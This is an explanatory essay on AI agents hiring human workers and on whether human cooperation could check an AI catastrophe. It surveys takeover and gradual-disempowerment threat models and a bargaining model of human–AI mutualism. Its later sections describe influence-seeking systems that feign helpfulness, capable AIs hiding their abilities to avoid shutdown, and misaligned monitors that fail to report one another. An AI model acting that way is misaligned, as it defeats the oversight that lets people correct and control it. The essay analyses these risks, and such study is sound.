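Some AI agents recruit workers directly. blooloop's *Andon Market* describes how Luna, the agent that runs the San Francisco shop, advertised its jobs and interviewed applicants by phone. Fortune reports that another Andon Labs agent did the same to find a barista for a café, and also screened applications and made offers. Luna's shop was losing money and could not have paid its workers for long without Andon Labs' funding.

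RentAHuman, a heavily publicised website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire strangers for single tasks. Its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people looking for work. In Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, the founder reports 500,000 users and $20,000 of monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. That revenue comes to 4 cents per user a month, and it is what the company takes in, such as subscriptions, not what workers earn.

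Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined all 303 public listings on 20 February. About a third had come through channels designed for software, but this is only a rough guide to how many came from AI, because people can use those channels and agents can post through the ordinary website. One account, which sometimes called itself Claude, posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining, "I need a body", and 31 people applied. That listing is the nearest thing in the study to an AI agent hiring someone to extend its own abilities.

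Hardly any of this led to a job. The listings offered places for 12,049 workers, and the paper's figures imply that requesters had filled between 0.8 and 2.4 per cent of them. Of 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired. One of the researchers applied for a small task, following an Instagram page, and sent proof of having done it. The requester never accepted the application or paid.

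A reporter for *Wired* did no better, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents*. He offered his time for $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days. One agent offered him $110 to take flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office as publicity for an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

The site had more listings by the end of May, though AI still seems to have posted few of them. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found 779 that asked for real work, more than half of which were already cancelled. Only 72, posted under 20 names, had a label linking them to an agent or bot, and nobody had verified the labels. Two rival sites had one listing between them. The study did not measure payments, so some workers may well have been paid, but neither it nor Mehta and Deshkumar's confirms any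 case in which an AI agent chose a worker and paid for a finished task.

Even where an agent does pay, it spends someone else's money. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that the agents usually work for a company or a developer, who can stop funding them. But the funder may not be watching. Mehta and Deshkumar found that an account named after a coding assistant had posted seven software and design jobs, and they suspect that such assistants could hire people without the developer's knowledge.

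The workers are unlikely to provide much of a check. Half the listings had 29 or more applications, and one had 7,815, for work that typically paid $25. People even applied for plainly suspicious tasks, such as opening batches of email accounts for someone else. A worker who objected to helping an AI would have had trouble avoiding it, because 300 of the 303 listings in February described the requester as human, including every one that came through the software channels.

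## What human involvement changes in theories of AI catastrophe

Luna, the AI that runs a shop in San Francisco, needed two people to work on the shop floor and a company to pay them. If every AI system depends on people like this, they might be able to prevent a catastrophe by refusing to help. The reassuring argument goes like this:

1. A runaway optimiser in a market can't keep growing without people who run it, supply it, trade with it or buy from it.
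2. People stop cooperating when the system harms them.
3. They stop while the system still needs them.

If all three claims are true, people will check the system before it causes a catastrophe, even if they care only about their own interests.

Today's AI systems need people to make their chips, maintain their data centres and pay their electricity bills. But a system can need people's work without needing their consent to its plans. *AI Corporation*, a set of slides on the website of the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes a hypothetical automated hedge fund that buys its data online, rents its computers and has no outside customers who could leave. An automated property company could hire an ordinary firm to renovate and manage its buildings, and monitor that firm's performance.

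Builders would work for the property company every day without deciding what it did with the rent. The slides therefore treat human oversight of key decisions as the crucial question, ahead of human involvement. Firms also have a profit motive to remove oversight, because people are slow, can take in only so many facts, and coordinate poorly.

A system also does not need everyone to cooperate. Suppose ten suppliers could each provide all the electricity it uses, and each has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is only 35 per cent. A law requiring all ten to refuse would work much better than leaving each to decide separately.

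### Going ahead despite the danger

People often keep cooperating with an optimiser because the harm falls on somebody else, as it did when landlords followed rent software. Human extinction would also harm the decision-maker, which should give them a stronger reason to stop. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, explains why even this may not be enough.

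One of its examples is a client choosing between an AI lawyer for $100 and a human lawyer for $10,000. The client believes that the AI has bad motives and that humanity is gradually losing power to systems like it. But using the AI for one legal case saves the client $9,900 and adds very little to the problem.

In another example, a developer must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet. The developer expects models to become a threat to humanity at some size, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this one is large enough. If the developer cares ten times as much about humanity's future as about their own career, avoiding the risk is worth a tenth of their career to them (1 per cent of ten). They therefore deploy the model if cancelling the project would damage their career by more than that.

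Rivals give a developer even less reason to stop. If there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody else will deploy a similar model, cancelling removes only a tenth of the risk, and that reduction is worth a hundredth of a career to the developer. Ten developers could all reason this way and deploy, though each would prefer that none of them did.

AI Impacts adds that in many scenarios the harm would come decades after the decision, and the benefits much sooner. An AI that mined coal aggressively could make money for a mining company long before it controlled enough resources to do serious damage.

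These cases are invented and depend heavily on the danger looking small. If the developer put the chance at 50 per cent and expected no rival to step in, avoiding the risk would be worth five careers, and the developer would stop. People are therefore more likely to withdraw from an obvious, close danger than from a small chance of losing everything.

### A single agent that outruns everyone

A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, and each assumes something about how people behave. In the most familiar threat model, a single AI becomes far more capable than people and takes control before anyone can respond. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI capabilities can exceed the human level and that building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. It calls for an aggressive policy response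 to prevent this.

People play a small part in this account. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, described a hypothetical AI that orders custom-made molecules from ordinary laboratories and gets someone to mix them through payment or trickery. The laboratories would have little reason to refuse what looks like a normal order, and the harm would come only after the AI no longer needed them. Traders and customers could restrain such a system only if it first had to grow slowly and in public.

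A commenter on *The Problem* pointed out that the world may change a great deal before such a system exists. AIs about as good as people at software engineering, AI research and computer security might be in use for several years first. The commenter thought this would substantially complicate the argument that AI would take over. For example, people could use the earlier systems to look for faults in the newer ones. People would also have handed over more of their work to AIs by then, so an AI that took control would need people less.

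### Could a trading system transform the world?

A debate in 2020 was about whether the profit motive would force developers to make AI safe. The AI researcher Rohin Shah had discussed a forecast of *transformative AI* (AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) in a newsletter on AI alignment. His own median date was about 2055. One reason to expect delays was that developers would have to make a model aligned, robust and reliable before they could profit from deploying it.

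A commenter disagreed, arguing that a system could be profitable if it pursued a measurable signal that tracked economic value, such as time spent on a social media site or a trading firm's income, and if the firm could limit its losses. Shah accepted that simple systems could make money without being aligned, since even basic statistical methods have done so, but replied that nobody could limit the possible damage from transformative AI.

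The commenter then suggested that a trading firm might develop the AI. If the firm lets the AI control 5 per cent of its fund and borrow nothing, the AI's ordinary mistakes can cost the fund at most 5 per cent. This cap does not prevent a catastrophe outside the fund, and the firm may never suffer a loss that warns of one.

Shah predicted that trading would not lead to transformative AI. The catastrophe would require a nearly all-knowing trading system whose developers wrongly believed it was not superintelligent, and Shah thought both unlikely. The commenter replied that the argument was about incentives. If a trading firm did have the most advanced AI, the commenter said, further research that ignored safety might never look unprofitable before the catastrophe.

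Later events partly support each side. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to trade, founded the AI developer DeepSeek in 2023. So trading profits helped pay for advanced AI, but DeepSeek built general language models, and no trading system has transformed the world.

The commenter has the better argument about incentives. Firms have a profit motive to fix only the faults that cost them money. OpenAI, for example, released a flattering version of GPT-4o despite its own staff's doubts, because users had rated it well.

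### Getting what people can measure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks a sudden takeover by a powerful, malicious AI is probably not how things will go wrong. His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two other failures. The first is a slow one in which people get more and more of what they can measure.

A campaign can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help to create the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes the search for measurable results much more powerful, so Christiano expects those results to shape society more and more. Companies would come to profit mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors would own shares in these companies, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking their money was affecting the world.

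People drive this failure, because customers, investors and voters reward the measured results. For a while they also check it by noticing faults and improving the proxies. Christiano expects this to stop working when the systems become too complex for human reasoning. People would then have to find repairs by trial and error, and that process would also be aimed at some easily measured goal. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Because people really would get richer for a time, a majority might never agree that something had gone wrong.

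Facebook's 2018 ranking change looks like an early case. But users quickly objected to ChatGPT's flattery, and a chatbot's covert political arguments had little effect. People are not yet as easy to manipulate as the later stages of Christiano's account require, though much stronger systems may be better at manipulating them.

The second failure begins when training produces systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever scores well, and an influence-seeking system would score well because good performance would help it gain influence. Christiano does not know how common such systems would be. People could give more responsibility only to systems that seemed helpful and straightforward, but an influence-seeking system would then do best by appearing that way. To catch it, people would need to understand it better than it understood their tests. If that became too hard, they would have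 to automate the monitoring, and the monitors could seek influence too.

A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might eventually cause many automated systems to fail together. If people could no longer recover from such a failure, influence-seeking systems would have more to gain by taking control than by remaining useful.

People matter a great deal at the start of this account, because they choose to give work to systems that seem useful. By the end they can no longer check those systems effectively, because they can't run the economy without them. Knight Capital's staff took about 45 minutes to stop even a simple trading program. Christiano adds that people who handle small failures well may never see a medium-sized one, and so may never agree to pay for expensive precautions.

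### Firms that replace their own people

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a catastrophe that does not depend on any one system seeking power. In Critch's "production web", companies begin to use software that does managers' jobs. The most automated companies negotiate and deliver fastest, so they win business from the others and eventually trade mainly with each other. In time, nobody can tell whether these companies are still serving people. They use up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

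Replacing one participant with a more cautious person would change very little, because a rival would take the business, just as other miners would replace a Bitcoin miner who quit on principle. The production web therefore depends on people's participation, at least until the companies can operate without them.

The scenario's later stages are harder to explain, because shareholders own the companies and need breathable air themselves. They would fail to stop the damage only if the automated managers no longer followed their wishes, or if each company gained so much by continuing that the owners could not agree on a common limit.

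Jan Kulveit and five colleagues applied a similar argument to governments and culture in a 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment. They argued that these institutions and the economy have served people's interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. For example, a government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated. It would have less reason to do so if AI companies paid most of the tax. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites earlier research which found that states tend to be less accountable to their citizens when they depend little on their taxes.

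People usually deal with a harmful company by asking the government to regulate it, and workers can pressure a bad government by striking. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would lose influence over the economy, the state and culture at the same time, and so could not use one to repair another. Here too, people drive the process by making decisions that each seem sensible, such as replacing an expensive employee with cheaper software. Voters could still slow this process if they acted while governments still depended on them.

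### Firms that sell only to each other

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined where full automation might lead. He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve human life, its workers want to support their families, and its chief executive wants a yacht. The company replaces each of them with a machine because machines are more profitable. An automated investment fund then buys the company, which starts making batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. The economy keeps growing without benefiting anyone.

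Alexander illustrates this with two firms, one that turns steel into mining robots and one that uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so they could keep trading even if no person wanted steel or robots.

Suppose a robot in such a loop takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and produces 12 tonnes before it wears out. Each generation is then 20 per cent larger than the last, and after 20 generations there are 38 robots for every one at the start. But if the firms must also trade 3 tonnes of steel per robot to outsiders for electricity, each robot uses 13 tonnes and produces 12, so the loop shrinks unless it gets more resources from outside. People can therefore check the loop as long as they control something it needs and can't make for itself.

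Alexander also gives a reason to doubt that the loop would begin. The first companies must sell to people, the next can sell to those companies, and so on, so every company ultimately serves a human demand. There is no demand for a closed loop, and nobody has a reason to finance one. By the same reasoning, people ultimately own every company, even if other companies hold some of the shares.

This is a good reply, but Alexander sees some ways around it. One is that a closed loop might form by accident. His example is a book about fly genetics whose price two pricing programs raised to more than $20 million in 2011. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27 per cent, enough to turn $100 into $20 million in just over 50 rounds. Nobody bought the book at that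 price, and one seller eventually cut it to about $106. This loop changed only listed prices and used hardly any resources. A loop of real factories would be much harder to start by accident and much harder to undo.

Purposes might also drift when many companies stand between a mine and the people it ultimately serves. If each of 100 layers kept 99 per cent of the purpose of the one before, about 37 per cent of the original purpose would remain. Alexander mentions a plan to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit tiny delays between the two markets, and he isn't sure whose needs the platforms would serve.

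A person could also create an owner that isn't human, such as an automated charity that supports research in mathematics. Alexander thinks such a charity would do little harm if it held only 0.1 per cent of the economy's wealth. But that share might grow. Suppose all wealth earns 5 per cent a year and the charity reinvests everything, while people spend enough that their wealth grows by only 2 per cent. The charity would own half of everything after about 240 years.

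Human participation weakens this threat model more than the others, because the threat requires that people are no longer the customers or the owners. Alexander does not expect this future, because he thinks superintelligence would probably emerge suddenly in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

### What people's cooperation is worth

The reassuring argument requires people to act while AI systems still need them. The philosopher Mohseni examines what happens as that need disappears. The paper is about whether people and AIs could sustain *mutualism*, biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners, through trade alone.

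In the model, people and AIs divide one unit of resources. People receive a share x, and their well-being is 1 − e^(−hx), where h is how productive resources are when people hold them. Before AI, h is 1 and people have everything, so their well-being is about 0.63. If AI raises h to 4, people are just as well off with a quarter of the resources.

The AIs use the remaining resources to pursue their own goal. With people's help they produce κ(1 − x), where κ is their capability. If they work alone they can keep everything, but they produce only κθ. Here θ is the AIs' independence, which runs from 0 if they can produce nothing without people to 1 if people add nothing. An AI that does not care about people, and has nothing to fear from them, gains from their help only if

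κ(1 − x) > κθ, which means x < 1 − θ

People also need a minimum share before they can help at all. In the following example, h is 4 and that minimum share is 5 per cent.

| AIs' independence (θ) | Most that AIs would give people | People's well-being at that share (before AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 152 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 137 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 100 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 52 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

Once θ passes 0.75, no offer the AIs would make leaves people as well off as they were before AI. People could refuse a bad offer, but without a deal they could still end up with less than they had before AI, because AIs might outbid them for land, energy and materials.

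Capability cancels out of the condition. If an AI becomes ten times as capable, it produces ten times as much both with and without people's help, so the share it is willing to give up stays the same. Capability matters mainly because more capable AIs are likely to become more independent of people.

Competition between AIs does not solve the problem because, as Mohseni explains, it affects the price of what people supply but does not create demand for it. Suppose κ is 100 and θ is 0.9, and several AIs want to work with the same people. An AI that loses the contest produces 90 on its own. The winner produces 100 before paying people, so it can offer them up to 10 per cent of the resources. At 11 per cent it would produce 89 and would rather have lost. Competition would therefore push the offer up to 10 per cent but no higher, however many AIs bid. If θ rises to 0.99, the limit falls to 1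 per cent, and when θ reaches 1 no AI bids.

Some economists reply with *comparative advantage*, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that the supply of AI is limited, so it may still make sense to leave well-paid work to people. Mohseni answers that what people add must be worth more than the resources they need. Horses could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived, but most were no longer worth their feed, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half. Smith allows for a similar exception if the energy that keeps people alive could run more AI instead.

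Even when AIs depend on people, a good deal for people is possible but not certain. The model uses a standard bargaining solution by the mathematician John Nash, weighted towards the stronger side. It picks the division that maximises the weighted product of both sides' gains over what they would have without a deal. Suppose people would keep 70 per cent of their pre-AI well-being if talks failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would then leave them only slightly above 70 per cent, and they would accept, even though they were better off before AI existed.

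People who compete with one another get especially bad deals. If several groups can supply the same thing, the AI can play them off against each other until each is no better off than it would be without a deal. This is why the thousands of people who apply for small jobs on RentAHuman are in a weak position. A small group that controlled all the advanced chips could bargain for much more, but everyone else would then depend on how that group treated them.

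A stop button gives people a second kind of leverage, because they can threaten to cause losses. Suppose AIs no longer need people, but people could still destroy 30 units of an output of 100. AIs could give people up to 30 per cent of the resources to prevent this and be no worse off. If output grew to 1,000 and people could still destroy only 30 units, that limit would fall to 3 per cent.

People might therefore do better to stop AI development before they lose their leverage, even though continuing could benefit both sides, because an AI that expects to become stronger can't easily make a believable promise to keep sharing later. But if people plan to stop any AI that becomes too capable, a capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities. Mohseni proves that, under certain conditions, every highly capable AI would hide its abilities, including aligned ones. People could then miss the moment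 to act because they could no longer tell from their tests how capable the AIs were.

The main result follows almost directly from the assumptions, since an AI that gains nothing from people has no selfish reason to pay them. The model is still useful because it shows that neither more capable AIs nor more competition between them would change this. The result depends on AIs becoming independent, which Mohseni assumes without proof. New kinds of work for people may keep appearing, which would preserve some of their leverage.

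### Markets, law and rivalry

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 2008 that AI will probably develop across many firms, without any one getting far ahead. In 2023 he described the most likely future as lawful capitalism, in which many organisations supply AIs, and law and competition push these organisations to give customers what they want. He accepted that firms sometimes pollute or cheat in ways people can't see, but considered such cases rare.

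Ordinary software suggests one weakness in this view. A commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* pointed out that software has many bugs even though customers would prefer fewer. In the commenter's experience, companies decide which bugs to fix based on their effect on revenue, as far as they can measure it. Competition therefore works best at correcting faults that customers notice and can connect to the product. It did little for American tenants, who could see their rent but couldn't see how the software had set it.

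Hanson's stronger argument concerns law. In 2009, as Mohseni summarises it, he wrote that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values, and that people could live on retirement income from what they own. Retired people today already rely on younger people who may not share their values. If AIs needed property law to deal with one another, they might hesitate to weaken it by taking what people owned. People could live well without working, even if they owned only a small part of the economy. One per cent of an economy that had grown a thousandfold would be ten times the size of today's whole economy.

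*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) uses history to question whether owning capital would keep humans in power. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the political system. They seemed well placed to keep their power, since the new factories and railways needed huge investments, but they lost it to other groups, peacefully in many countries. Many of them stayed rich, which makes the example less worrying. However, they could live alongside the new industrialists, who needed the same food and air, while AIs might use the land for other purposes.

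The law can also fail to protect people even if nobody breaks it. A much more capable company could take their property through contracts they didn't understand, persuasive advertising and lobbying for new rules. Even good laws have to be enforced. Mohseni argues that once people have lost their leverage, enforcement would have to come from another AI, whose attitude to people would matter, or from a limit built into the AIs themselves.

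Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, is more optimistic and expects unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights instead of using force (*Matthew Barnett's Shortform*). They could then get jobs, buy property and trade with people, which might leave people better off overall because both sides gain from trade and specialisation. Barnett has also argued that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people lose nothing if AIs can get what they want without taking anything people have. The two disagree mainly about whether AIs' goals will have a limit, because an AI that always wants more will eventually want people's land and energy too.

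Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, proposed a different safeguard in 2019. He argued that developers could get the benefits of superintelligence from many separate services, each with its own task, budget and deadline. Some services could produce designs while others checked them for faults. If the services had different training and information, and could not count on interacting again, it would be hard for them to work together against people.

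This would let people check systems they could not understand unaided. But firms have been giving agents broader tasks, such as running a shop or managing someone's purchases, because customers want to hand over whole jobs. Separate systems can also cooperate without any plan to do so, as the pricing algorithms did when they learned to keep prices high.

Mohseni calculates when monitoring would keep aligned AIs in the majority. Suppose aligned AIs leave 25 per cent of their resources to people, while misaligned ones keep everything and use it to spread. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 40 per cent of their resources, the average penalty is 20 per cent. That is less than the 25 per cent aligned AIs give up, so misaligned AIs still spread. If monitors take 60 per cent, the average penalty is 30 per cent and the misaligned AIs die out. Customers can also impose the penalty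 by leaving, and developers can do so by retiring a model.

If the monitors come from the same population as the AIs they watch, some may be misaligned and fail to report others. In the example with the larger penalty, misaligned AIs would then take over once they made up more than about 17 per cent of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the group they watch, which fits Drexler's advice to use systems that differ from one another. People would have to insist on this even when it was cheaper to use copies of one model for both the work and the monitoring.
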